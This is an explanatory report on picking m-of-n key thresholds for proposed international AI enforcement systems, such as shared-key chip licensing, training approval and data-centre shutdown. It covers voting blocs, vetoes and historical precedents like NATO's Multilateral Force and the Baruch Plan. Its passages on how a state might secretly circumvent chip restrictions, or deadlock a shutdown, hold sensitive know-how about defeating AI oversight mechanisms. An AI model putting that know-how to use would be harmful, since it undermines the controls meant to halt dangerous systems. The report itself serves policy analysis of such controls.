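# Choosing m-of-n thresholds for AI enforcement keys held by states that vote in blocs

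## What an m-of-n threshold does, and what blocs do to it

An AI enforcement system is hardware or software that can stop, limit or unlock AI computing on the order of an international body or a group of states. Nobody has built one, but researchers have proposed several because they think that some AI systems may turn out to be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, that governments would then want a way to halt them, and that no government would trust a rival with sole control. The proposals therefore divide control among n states (or groups of states). Each holds a cryptographic key, and the system acts only if at least m of them authorise it. This rule is called an m-of-n threshold.

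Choosing m is hard because allied states often act together. A bloc is a set of key-holders that authorise or refuse together. If m is low, one bloc may hold enough keys to disable or take over the system without anyone else's consent (a seizure). If m is high, one bloc may be able to indefinitely prevent a shutdown that everyone else considers urgent (a blockade).

Governments have begun to discuss the institutions but not, so far, the voting rules, and reports of two proposals from September 2026 mention none. On 22 September leaders and ministers from 21 countries, with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of the most capable AI models. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.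 The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign, and a shared-key system would be of little use without most of them. Four days later Singapore's foreign minister told the UN General Assembly that states should explore a framework convention on AI safeguards, with "mechanisms to intervene" when autonomous systems misbehave, according to *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026).

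*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed the new intergovernmental body's treaty in July. Such an organisation needs a procedure for its own business, but voting on a budget differs from using a key that acts on a chip. National debates are no further along. The UK government rejected calls for a kill switch in September, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). A month later, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) called it "dangerously unclear" who would pull the trigger, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Actual voting rules are found only in the research literature, which is older and openly speculative.

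### How to split a key

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that opens if and only if six or more of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they need 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Each group of five needs its own lock that none of its members can open but any other scientist can, and there are 462 such groups.

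Shamir's scheme uses points on a curve instead of padlocks. If any two holders should be able to recover a secret number, say 7, the curve is a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x. Each holder gets one point on it, so the first gets (1, 10), the second (2, 13) and the third (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. For a threshold of m, the line becomes a random polynomial of degree m − 1, which takes m points to determine. Shamir does the arithmetic modulo a prime number, so that every possible secret remains equally likely to someone who holds m − 1 shares.

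Shamir's own example was a company that signs its cheques digitally. Three executives insert their cards, and a device rebuilds the signing key from the three shares, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Rival states would not like that device, because it briefly holds the whole key. Threshold signatures avoid this problem. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes a threshold scheme as one in which several parties carry out a cryptographic operation, such as signing or decryption, while the secret key stays divided among them. ICMC's *Threshold Cryptography* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, adds that the parties never reconstruct the key. In a cruder design, each state signs with its own ordinary key and the chip counts the valid signatures. The two designs are equivalent for counting votes.

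None of this is unusual, but formal standardisation is still some way off. NIST published the final version of its call for such schemes, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), in January 2026, and in October it was still hosting preview talks by prospective submitters.

Shamir also thought threshold schemes ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests" who have to cooperate. He warned that requiring unanimous consent gives each member a veto and can paralyse the group. He proposed choosing m and n so that a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can block. He did not say how large these should be, which hardly matters for signing a company's cheques.

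### What the keys would control

States might use shared keys to control four different things, and the threshold means something different for each.

The earliest detailed discussion concerns the start of a training run, the long and expensive computation that produces a new AI model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) considers spreading control over a metaphorical "start switch" among several parties, who would cast digital "votes" and "vetoes" on how large amounts of computing power are used. Modified chips would begin work only once all the parties had cryptographically signed the workload. The paper compares this with permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons that require more than one authorised person to open. It calls the idea speculative and says only extreme scenarios might justify it. It also warns that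 multiparty control makes it harder for one actor to do something reckless alone but gives enormous power to everyone who can veto. Voters would also need to know what they are voting on, and the owner of a training run may want to keep its details from them.

Keys could instead control which rules AI chips enforce. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an added security processor that enforces rules, for example that the chip must not train models above a certain size unless they pass safety checks. The processor would accept new rules only if all participants in an agreement, or some large fraction of them, had signed the update. Each update would expire after a set time, perhaps three months, and a chip without a valid update would lock down.

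The third possible object is a trained model. A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware. States could encrypt the weights and split the decryption key among themselves, so that nobody could load the model unless m of them consented. Threshold schemes already cover decryption, so this would take no new mathematics. But it may work only once, because if an unencrypted copy of the weights leaves the protected hardware, refusing to decrypt them again achieves nothing.

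Last, keys could shut down data centres that are already running. Emergency shutdown is routine in other industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, where safety systems halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, *AI Kill Switches*). For AI chips, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews a design with thousands of small security blocks spread across each chip. Every block periodically needs a fresh cryptographic licence. If none arrives, the block halts the circuitry it controls and the chip stops working. A milder design cuts an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance.

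Ansari's survey rates 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness. It puts shared control of training runs in the lowest category, "speculative", and reports that no prototype exists. Off-switches on the chip still need research and development. Ansari finds that people have proposed dividing the power to disable chips among several independent jurisdictions, but that no one has designed such a system in detail. Ansari considers the main obstacle political, because many states would not accept a remote switch that someone else could use as leverage.

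### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists distinguish two kinds of properties that a shared system can violate: safety, which requires that some bad thing never happens, and liveness, which requires that some good thing eventually happens. A safety violation occurs at a definite moment, and nothing that follows can undo it. No finite record can prove a liveness violation, because the good thing might still happen later.

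The distinction matters because safety alone is trivially easy to satisfy. A system that does nothing meets every safety property because it never does anything bad, as the newsletter Computer Things points out, but it also never does anything good.

For an enforcement system, safety means never taking an action it should not take, such as a wrongful shutdown or a takeover by one bloc. Liveness means taking needed actions in time. Under the strict computer science definition, a missed deadline violates safety, because it happens at an identifiable moment. This report treats it as a liveness failure because a shutdown after the disaster is useless, and the distinction that matters here is between acting wrongly and failing to act.

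For states, inaction can be dangerous, a problem that the programmers' version does not prepare them for. If the keys start training runs, inaction means that no training happens, but if the keys order shutdowns, inaction leaves a dangerous model running.

### Counting keys, forwards and backwards

If b of the n key-holders refuse, n − b remain, and the action fails if that is fewer than m. The smallest number of refusals that stops an action, the blocking number, is therefore n − m + 1. Aarne and Petrie (who write k for m) give n − m as the number of votes a state needs for a veto of its own. That is one too few, because a state with n − m keys leaves exactly m in other hands, which is enough to go ahead.

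The threshold and the blocking number always add up to n + 1, so raising the threshold by one means that seizure takes one more key and blockade takes one fewer. If the threshold is half the keys or fewer, two separate groups can each reach it, and one could order a shutdown while the other orders a restart.

The threshold for letting data centres run also sets the threshold for stopping them. If data centres need an operating licence with 11 of 15 possible signatures, five refusals shut them down, so a high threshold for running is a low threshold for stopping. In the multiparty scheme that Sastry and colleagues describe, every party has to sign before a training run begins, so a single refusal prevents it. Aarne and Petrie discuss the opposite extreme, an operating licence that is valid with a signature from any one of a set of major states. A chip under that rule stops only if every one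 of those states withholds its signature, which they offer as a protection against abuse. Someone could fairly call both designs consensus rules, the first for running and the second for stopping.

Whether a threshold is "high" or "low" therefore depends on the action and the default, which is what the system does if the key-holders reach no decision. Any five key-holders can stop the machines under either a 5-of-15 rule for ordering a shutdown or an 11-of-15 rule for renewing a licence.

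The two designs differ, though, when key-holders don't respond. Suppose three of the fifteen are unreachable because of a war, a coup or a lost key. If the chips run by default and stop on five signatures, those five must now come from the remaining twelve key-holders. If the chips stop by default and run on eleven signatures, the three absences count as refusals, and only two deliberate refusals are needed to stop the chips. In both cases, absences favor the default. Ansari lists the unresponsive signatory among the questions that proposals for multiparty control leave open.

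A shutdown order can also take effect at once, whereas a refusal to renew takes effect only when the current licence runs out. With a three-month licence, that could be three months too late. Shorter licences shorten the delay but require more frequent votes, and each vote gives someone a chance to hold out.

### Fifteen keys and three blocs

In this example, fifteen states hold one key each. The keys authorise an order to shut down a set of data centres, which keep running by default.

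Suppose first that each state decides independently. At m = 5, any of the 3,003 possible groups of five states can order the shutdown, and eleven states must refuse to prevent it. At m = 11, eleven states must agree and any five can block. At m = 8, any eight states can order the shutdown and any eight can block it. Shamir recommended this balanced arrangement, with n equal to 2m − 1, for storing keys. If seven of the fifteen shares are destroyed, the remaining eight still work, and a thief who then steals seven of those eight cannot recover the key.

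If the same fifteen states form three blocs of five, and the members of each bloc always authorise or refuse together, the keys stay the same but there are only three separate decisions.

| Threshold m | Keys that block | Blocs needed to order the shutdown | Blocs needed to block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 11 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

At m = 5, each bloc can shut everything down by itself, and the 3,003 possible groups of five keyholders reduce to three. Raising the threshold to 11 to prevent seizure would let each bloc block action by itself, because the system would then act only if all three agreed.

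When three blocs hold five keys each and each bloc votes together, every threshold from 6 to 10 requires two blocs to agree. Bargaining over which of these thresholds to adopt would therefore change nothing, even though six of fifteen is a minority and ten of fifteen is a two-thirds majority. The fifteen possible thresholds amount to only three rules (any one bloc, any two, or all three), and adding states still leaves three if the newcomers join the existing blocs in equal numbers. Dividing each state's vote among several representatives would not help either, since states would probably make their representatives vote together, as Aarne and Petrie expect.

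Blocs also weaken Shamir's guarantee. He was thinking of mishaps that affect shares separately, and a system with m = 8 survives seven such losses. With blocs, shares are lost five at a time, so the same system survives if one bloc refuses but fails if two do.

In practice, states sometimes break with their bloc, and the thresholds from 6 to 10 then have different effects again. At m = 6, a united bloc needs to win over only one outside state to order a shutdown, but five to block one. At m = 10, it needs five to order a shutdown and one to block it. At m = 8, it needs three either way. The choice within that range therefore sets how many outside states a bloc would have to bribe, frighten or persuade. How much safety this adds depends on how likely each state is to defect or to misjudge the danger, which cannot be worked out by counting votes.

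When two of three blocs must agree, no bloc can seize the system or block it alone, but two can still combine against the third. Aarne and Petrie describe the same problem in a related setting, where three major powers must renew the chips' rules by majority. Any two could refuse together and make demands of the other one. The protection against a single bloc also depends on the blocs being of similar size, because if one bloc holds half the keys or more, any threshold lets it either seize the system or block it alone.

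There are four main views on what to do about this. One is to give each major power a veto, because a state that could build its own chips will not submit to a system that others might turn against it. Another is to decide by majority without vetoes, because if any single power can block a shutdown, it may never happen. A third is to move away from one key per state, either by weighting the votes or by requiring two majorities at once, for instance of states and of computing power. The fourth is to set different thresholds for stopping AI systems, restarting them and changing the rules, instead of using a single number.

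## The case for a veto for each major power

A major power can refuse to join an enforcement system, or join and later leave, so its designers have to offer that power something better than staying out. Supporters of a veto think a major power will stay out unless it can block decisions aimed at it. Aarne and Petrie make this case in the most detail, for their proposed AI chips with a security processor that enforces rules.

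In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, every rule change needs the signatures of all the approvers. They assume a small set of approvers, each a major state or group of states with real bargaining power. The factory installs the approvers' public keys in the device's security processor during assembly. When new rules arrive, the processor checks the signatures against those keys and rejects the rules if any signature is missing. With five approvers, this is a 5-of-5 threshold with a blocking number of one. Aarne and Petrie like this design because no group can change the rules to suit its own politics. A change goes through only if governments that disagree about much else all think the risk justifies it.

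### What a state risks without a veto

The main alternative to a veto is to let a majority or supermajority of members change the rules. Aarne and Petrie worry that the members would then pass rules that hurt one state in particular. If a country's data centres mostly use one type of chip, a rule that slows down that type slows down that country without naming it. A rule against a type of AI model could do the same. Members might pass such rules because of a political quarrel with the country, or to force a leading AI developer to share its technology.

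A state can be sure of blocking an action only if it can do so alone. Under an 11-of-15 rule, blocking takes five votes, so a state with one key needs four other governments to vote with it every time. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to bargain for a veto in practice, whatever the formal rule, so they build their analysis around approvers.

Aarne and Petrie consider two ways the chips themselves could protect outvoted states. The first is a permanent rule that blocks any later rule favouring or harming particular states, but a chip can only apply precise technical tests, and it is hard to turn "fair to every state" into one. The second is a fallback mode, in which a chip whose owner rejects the new rules can still run small or previously approved workloads. This would make losing a vote less damaging, but it would be very hard to build into early versions, and they think major states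 would still refuse to be shut out of frontier AI research indefinitely.

How much this matters depends on how tempting it is to leave the agreement. Aarne and Petrie have a simple model of that decision with two rivals. They value a working agreement at 1, winning an AI race at 1.5, and both losing the race and a catastrophe at 0. If an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, breaking the agreement first has an expected value of 1.5 × 0.9 × p, where p is the state's chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs. Staying is better as long as p is below 0.74.

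The model has no voting rule, but one is easy to add. A state that expects its rivals to outvote it sometimes will value the agreement at less than 1, say 0.8. It then does better by leaving once p, its chance of winning, passes 0.59. Few governments would put their chance of winning at 75%, but the leader in AI could easily believe it has a 60% chance. These numbers are guesses and the result is sensitive to them, but a state that fears being outvoted needs less of an advantage to leave than one that doesn't.

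A state with its own chip industry could leave the arrangement gradually by producing chips without the security processor, which would give the others a chance to react. Aarne and Petrie point out that no state has the whole supply chain for frontier chips at home. But Ansari warns that the concentration of chip manufacturing, which makes hardware controls possible, will not last indefinitely. A state that accepts a rule without a veto today because leaving is impractical may be able to leave in ten years.

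### A council of two

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods, went further in November 2025 and published a complete draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes banning training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a limit some models had already passed, and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

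The draft agreement has no shared keys, but its voting rules amount to a 2-of-2 threshold. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. All of the council's "proactive" decisions and any treaty amendments would need consensus, and without it nothing would change. A technical body would track chips and maintain the detailed definitions. Either country could veto that body's decisions, although its director could make emergency changes for thirty days.

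Scher and colleagues give two main reasons. The first is the power of the United States and China. Most frontier AI development is centred in these two countries, so an agreement would fail if either stayed out, and together they could probably bring in nearly everyone else. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The second reason is speed, because the council can adapt the agreement faster when fewer parties have to approve a change. They add that consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax its limits.

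That last advantage depends on the default, because a veto over changes favours whatever rules are already in force. Under the draft treaty, large training runs are illegal unless both countries agree to allow them, so the more cautious country can keep the ban in place by refusing. In Aarne and Petrie's design, new rules need every approver's signature, but a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, can extend expiring rules. If the existing rules are permissive, a less cautious country can block stricter ones, and the permissive rules stay in force as long as enough approvers would rather extend them than let the chips lock down.

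Even a ban can weaken while the council is deadlocked. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year as methods improve. At that rate, after two years a training run at the limit would produce a system that takes nine times as much computation today. This is partly why they want to ban research into better methods. If some of that research continued despite the ban, though, the limit would have to come down, and keeping it down for more than thirty days would require both countries to agree.

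Inspections are more awkward because a surprise inspection of a suspicious site would also need consensus, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own data centres. The draft offers two ways around this. First, both countries would run their own verification programmes, using their intelligence services, and the technical body would have to pass on everything it learned. Second, any party with credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence could take "protective actions" as a last resort, including cyber sabotage and military strikes, without the council's permission. The council would review the action afterwards.

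The veto would cover only what the council does, and each country would still face the other's missiles. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. If China blocked a decision that the United States considered essential, the United States' remaining options would include bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country. Supporters of a shared off-switch hope to avoid that choice, but a 2-of-2 rule brings it back whenever the two countries disagree.

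### The cost of losing and the cost of agreeing

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock worked out a general theory of such choices in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, available on Econlib, they ask which voting rule a rational person would want for a group before knowing what it will vote on. The person weighs two costs that both depend on how many of the N members have to agree.

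The first is the harm from decisions that others make against the person's interests. It is highest if any single member can act for the whole group. It falls as more members have to agree, and it reaches zero at unanimity, because people do not consent to their own harm.

The second is the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rises with the number who have to agree. It rises slowly at low thresholds, because the others can turn to someone else if one member demands too much. Near unanimity there is nobody else to turn to, so a member can gain by holding out. Buchanan and Tullock think that bargaining costs might approach infinity for a large group that needs unanimity, if one includes the value of the deals that never happen.

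The best rule is the one with the lowest sum of the two costs. A simple majority has no special status in the theory, and the best threshold depends on what the group can do to its members. For ordinary public services, losing a vote does little harm and a moderate threshold is best. For decisions that could take away someone's property, the first cost stays high until nearly everyone has to agree. A person may then prefer no collective decision to one made by majority. In one of their examples, a zoning change fails in some towns if a fifth of the nearby owners object.

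A state's AI capacity is much more like the property than the public services. A government that runs part of its economy and armed forces on AI would be giving other states the ability to switch those off, and it could hardly sue for damages if they did. By this reasoning, it should insist on a veto or something close to one.

But Buchanan and Tullock also count a failure to act together as a cost, in another chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*. Suppose, using invented figures, that vetoes for all major powers would remove a 2% yearly chance that others wrongly disable a state's AI, but would add one percentage point to the yearly chance that a necessary shutdown fails. The state should then want the vetoes only if losing its AI would be more than half as bad as the disaster that the shutdown would have prevented. A government that imagines the disaster as a serious accident, perhaps in another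 country, will accept the vetoes, while one that imagines human extinction will reject them. Much of the disagreement about vetoes is over how bad these two losses are relative to each other, which the theory cannot settle.

The theory is more helpful on how many vetoes to grant. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock compare bargains between two people with bargains among three. If one of two people refuses, the deal fails and that person loses everything it would have brought them. With three people, each depends on two others and feels less responsible for the outcome, so everyone holds out longer. The time and effort needed to agree keep growing with the size of the group, probably at an increasing rate. They also distinguish between needing everyone in a group and needing the same number from a larger group. Agreement is harder to reach among all eight members of a council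 than among any eight of fifteen, because the council of eight cannot replace a difficult member. The theory therefore gives only modest grounds for objecting to a veto for each of two or three powers, but strong grounds for objecting to one for each of fifteen.

Buchanan and Tullock assume that people choose the rule without knowing which side they will usually be on, so everyone expects to win some votes and lose others. They warn that their analysis has little relevance where permanent coalitions are predictable and one of them clearly has the upper hand, which is often true of states that vote in blocs. Aarne and Petrie likewise think that states might accept a supermajority rule if they were sufficiently unsure who would be its target, but China and the United States would have a fairly good idea who that would be. A state that expects to be in the minority for decades has no reason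 to accept its losses in return for future wins, so it will want a veto even where a neutral designer would choose a lower threshold.

### NATO's Multilateral Force

The closest historical precedent is the Multilateral Force, a shared nuclear fleet that the United States offered its NATO allies in December 1960 and that never sailed. The first proposal was for five submarines with eighty Polaris missiles, and a later one was for surface ships, with crews from several countries. *The Multilateral Force debates* (Kustnetsov, 2004) explains that the purpose was mainly political. European governments doubted that the United States would risk its own cities for theirs, and American officials worried that West Germany might build its own bomb. The force would have given the allies a share in nuclear weapons while about 95% of NATO's nuclear arsenal stayed American.

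In early 1963, President Kennedy's guidelines for negotiations on sharing the missiles proposed a committee that could fire them only by unanimous vote. Under this rule, the United States would keep its veto. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from one discussion with Kennedy, a participant argued that Washington did not need to give up its veto because it could insist on unanimity. Secretary of State Dean Rusk seems to have told the Dutch foreign minister in June 1963 that the American president would keep the power to use the weapons, according to Dutch cabinet minutes cited in the Wilson Center's *Present at the Undoing*. A year later, the British defence secretary told Parliament that his government assumed "an American veto would apply" (Hansard, 1964).

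West Germany came closest to wanting majority control. Its negotiators disliked the idea that other European countries could veto the use of nuclear weapons on German territory, although Kustnetsov adds that in April 1963 Chancellor Adenauer accepted the need for American consent. His successor's defence minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, talked openly of persuading the Americans to give up any special veto once the force existed. The Harvard Crimson's *Germany and MLF* noted that the Germans were due to pay 40% of the costs. American officials did not rule out giving up the veto in the distant future. Time's *NATO Facts Without Flowers* described a version in which the United States would keep its veto at first, and some executive body of the participating nations would eventually control the fleet.

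The smaller allies argued about who would sit on that body. *Note by Head of MD Cabinet on 10th Meeting of MLF Group* (Wilson Center Digital Archive), an Italian defence ministry memo from January 1964, records the positions. Italy accepted that only a small committee could take the decision to fire. It wanted to choose members by how much they paid and thought it unacceptable to leave Italy out. Britain preferred to choose them by nuclear capability, which would have given Britain a seat. The Dutch did not want the nuclear powers to have a monopoly. A senior Turkish official privately warned that seating Germany without the other non-nuclear allies would help Soviet propaganda.

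They never settled it, because the project collapsed for other reasons. France had rejected the force in January 1963 in favour of its own nuclear weapons, and in late 1964 it began threatening to leave NATO and disrupt the Common Market if Germany joined. Britain considered the force expensive and unnecessary, and proposed an alternative, the Atlantic Nuclear Force, which caused another year's delay. Moscow objected to any German access to nuclear weapons. In December 1964, President Johnson stopped pressing the allies. His directive, quoted in a De Gruyter edition of German diplomatic documents, ruled out any plan that Britain or Germany found unacceptable, or that the Americans had not discussed with France in advance. Britain and Germany could thus each veto the creation of the force. In December 1966, NATO instead established the Nuclear Planning Group, where, according to the U.S. State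 Department, allies discussed nuclear questions. The group gave them no joint power to release the weapons.

The episode supports part of the case for vetoes. The state that supplied the warheads would not give up its veto, at least at the start, and its allies mostly accepted this. A state that supplies most of the world's AI chips would probably insist on a veto too. But a veto may not be enough to bring in a power that wants a capability of its own. France had already refused when Kennedy offered unanimity, and the offer did not change its position.

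A major power would also have more at stake in an AI enforcement system than the United States had in the shared fleet. If the allies had blocked a launch from the fleet, the United States could still have fired the rest of its arsenal, so their vetoes threatened little. An enforcement system might cover nearly all of a state's advanced chips, with no national reserve, which would give a major power even more reason to insist on a veto. Deadlock could also be more dangerous. If the fleet's committee could not agree, the missiles stayed in their tubes, which was the safe outcome except in war, whereas a dangerous AI system keeps running if key-holders cannot agree to shut it down.

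### Risk-takers, holdouts and small states

Aarne and Petrie admit that their design has a serious weakness. If every approver has to agree that a risk justifies a new rule, the approver most tolerant of risk decides how much risk everyone takes. Adding approvers makes this worse. If each has an independent 90% chance of recognising a given danger, two approvers both recognise it 81% of the time, five all do so 59% of the time, and fifteen only 21% of the time. Governments share evidence and would not judge independently, so the decline would be less steep, but it would not go away. More approvers would also take longer to agree, which matters because AI develops quickly.

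The natural way to make unanimous approval more likely is to keep the number of approvers very small, but this does not help if a single government is reckless or does not believe in the danger at all. Supporters of the veto can reply that excluding such a government would be no better, since it would then build AI under no rules. That is true for new rules on future training, but it is less convincing for an emergency shutdown, where a system without the reckless government could at least switch off everyone else's machines.

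Holdouts are a different problem, because they may agree that the rule is needed but refuse anyway to get something in return. Buchanan and Tullock do not regard every payment to a holdout as waste. In their example of a factory whose smoke bothers the neighbours, the neighbours can pay part of the cost of cleaner equipment so that everyone has a reason to agree. States could likewise compensate a country that would lose the most from a shutdown. Aarne and Petrie mention that some people might welcome the leverage if weaker approvers used it to demand a fairer share of AI's benefits or stricter safety rules. But neighbours can bargain over smoke for years, while in an emergency a holdout can demand more as time runs out.

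The worst holdout in Aarne and Petrie's account is an approver that secretly finds a way around the restrictions on its own chips. It can then train whatever it likes while its rivals' chips still obey the rules, and it can keep those rules in place by refusing to sign any change. If extending the rules also needed every signature, it could even switch off its rivals' chips by letting the rules expire, which is one reason Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller number of approvers extend them. In a two-party bargain, whoever refuses usually loses too, but this approver gains from the deadlock. Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility could put key states off the whole arrangement. So giving every major power a veto persuades each to join, but also gives each a reason to fear the other members' vetoes.

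Small states get little from any of this. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc of them could act as one collective approver, which would give the members a reason to cooperate. But the bloc would have to choose its own m and n, with all the difficulties that the major powers avoided by taking a seat each. If thirty states share a seat and sign by majority, fifteen of them can withhold the signature and stop a rule that every major power supports. If they need unanimity, one state can. Scher and colleagues offer less. Their council could invite selected countries to debate but not to vote, and all parties could recommend amendments. They expect other states to join because those states come to fear superintelligence, want security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, or face sanctions. They leave room for more council members but decline to say who those should be. Italy and Britain's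 quarrel over the firing committee suggests that negotiating this would take a long time.

A last argument for the veto, which applies whatever major powers will tolerate, is that AI development might affect everyone's survival and arguably should not go ahead over the objection of a large part of humanity. Aarne and Petrie note that one could embrace any approver's power to halt the industry for this reason. They think this would work best if the veto applied only to chips for AI research and development, while hospitals and power grids kept using existing models on other chips. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes vetoes below the level of states. It would let research institutions and affected communities block military uses of AI research, because ethics reviews without such a power rarely stop anything.

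The argument for a veto is good when a refusal keeps new and possibly dangerous systems from being created. If a government is wrong to refuse, the world waits longer for a better model. People may die as a result if the model would have helped to cure diseases, but the delay does not put humanity at risk. The argument does not apply to a shutdown order. When a dangerous system is already running, a government that refuses to sign forces the risk on all the others over their objections.

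## The case for majority decision without a veto

Supporters of majority decision argue that if one state can block a shutdown order, that state sets the level of risk for everyone. The encyclopedia article *Majority Rule* reports an old argument of this kind, that any stricter rule allows a minority to frustrate the majority "and thus, in a sense, to rule".

A threshold near half also means that only a large bloc can seize control of enforcement or block it. With fifteen keys and a threshold of eight, a bloc needs eight keys to do either, and any other threshold makes one of them easier.

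Majorities are also good at correcting individual mistakes. If fifteen states each have an independent 90% chance of recognising a danger, all of them recognise it only about 21% of the time, but at least eight do so more than 99.99% of the time. If each state also has a 10% chance of seeing a danger that isn't there, at least eight make that mistake together about once in 30,000 cases. Even if each state judges correctly only 60% of the time, the majority is right 79% of the time. Voting in blocs removes much of this advantage. If the same states form three blocs of five and each bloc judges as one, the majority of blocs is right 65% of the time, hardly better than a single state.

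### A council of fifteen

In September 2025 the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would settle most questions by majority vote. A fifteen-member Executive Council would oversee a new international agency. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the UK and the US) would each have a seat, and the treaty's members would elect ten other states, spread across the world's regions, for two-year terms. Each council member would have one vote, and none would have a veto.

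By majority vote, the council could order a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice. A majority could also find that a country had broken the treaty and require that country to give up AI hardware. Two-thirds would have to agree to appoint or recall the agency's Director-General, or to exempt uses such as medical technology from the limits on training. The council could meet only if two-thirds of its members were present.

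The draft involves no shared keys, but its voting rules work like thresholds of 8-of-15 and 10-of-15.

| Decision | Votes to pass it | Votes to defeat it | Absences that prevent a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection or new technical limit, all 15 voting | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| New technical limit, only 10 voting | 6 | 5 | 1 more |
| New Director-General or exemption, all 15 voting | 10 | 6 | 6 |

The quorum gives a minority more power than it would have under the voting rule alone. Suppose nine members want to inspect a site and six don't. If everyone attends, the inspection goes ahead by nine votes to six. If the six stay away, the council is one member short of its quorum and cannot vote. By staying away, the same six could also let the Director-General's emergency changes lapse after thirty days. Against a disciplined opposition, the majority rule therefore works like a 10-of-15 threshold, because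 six members can block a decision and a bloc of eight cannot act unless two others attend.

Opponents who stay away can also make a change easier to pass. Changes to technical limits need a majority only of the members "present and voting", so if five opponents are absent and the sixth attends, six votes are enough. A quorum of eight would solve the first problem, because opponents could then block no more by staying away than by voting no. A shared-key system would avoid both problems, because the chips would count signatures against a fixed number, regardless of who failed to respond.

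The permanent members would have little protection. The ten elected members are enough for a quorum and a two-thirds majority, so they could find that the United States had broken the treaty and order it to give up its AI chips. The five permanent members could not stop this by voting against it or staying away unless at least one elected member joined them.

The draft does leave an outvoted state some ways to resist. An inspected country has to approve the inspectors. A country can withdraw with a year's notice, although during that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Any party can also veto amendments to the voting procedures, including the majority rule.

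Two months later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which produced both documents, published the plan by Scher and colleagues for a two-country council in which each country has a veto. They justify this design by the two countries' power and the speed of a small council.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed giving up part of its own veto for similar reasons. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, its representative on the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, presented *The Baruch Plan* (1946). An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, and license and inspect the rest. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had.

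Baruch thought a treaty outlawing the bomb would fail, as earlier promises to renounce weapons had, unless punishment for breaking it was swift and certain. But under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a country only if all five permanent members agreed. Any of the five could therefore break the treaty and then veto its own punishment. Baruch wanted no veto "to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", though he said he was concerned with the veto only as it affected atomic energy.

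His other reason was that there could be little time for debate. He thought a country starting from nothing would need several years to build a bomb. But once the authority had built plants around the world, a country that seized one might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The same reasoning applies to a shutdown order, and more strongly if the AI system is already running.

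According to a parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand, the Commission went beyond punishment and proposed that no government should be able to use a veto to obstruct inspections or the control agency's other work. Columbia Journalism School's *Creating the Postwar World* records that a grave violation might also give other countries a right of self-defence, so the plan did not rely entirely on voting.

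The Soviet Union objected that it would always be outvoted. In March 1947 its representative, Andrei Gromyko, told the Security Council that a majority in the control body might make one-sided decisions and that the Soviet people could not count on its goodwill. *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, a newspaper report in the Papers Past archive, adds that he refused to let an international authority interfere in a country's economic life. He wanted punishment to remain with the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

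Gromyko was right about the votes. On 30 December 1946 the Commission had approved its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a cable from the Australian delegation. The Security Council then had eleven members and needed seven votes, including those of the permanent five, to punish a country. If the plan had kept the seven-vote requirement and dropped the vetoes, blocking a punishment would have taken five votes, but the Soviet Union could rely on only two.

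The plan was effectively dead by early 1947, according to the US Department of Energy's *International Control*. The General Assembly still endorsed the majority's version by 40 votes to 6 in November 1948, according to a declassified American chronology published by ICAAD. The majority had won every vote but had no means of making the minority comply. Ten months later, President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had set off an atomic explosion.

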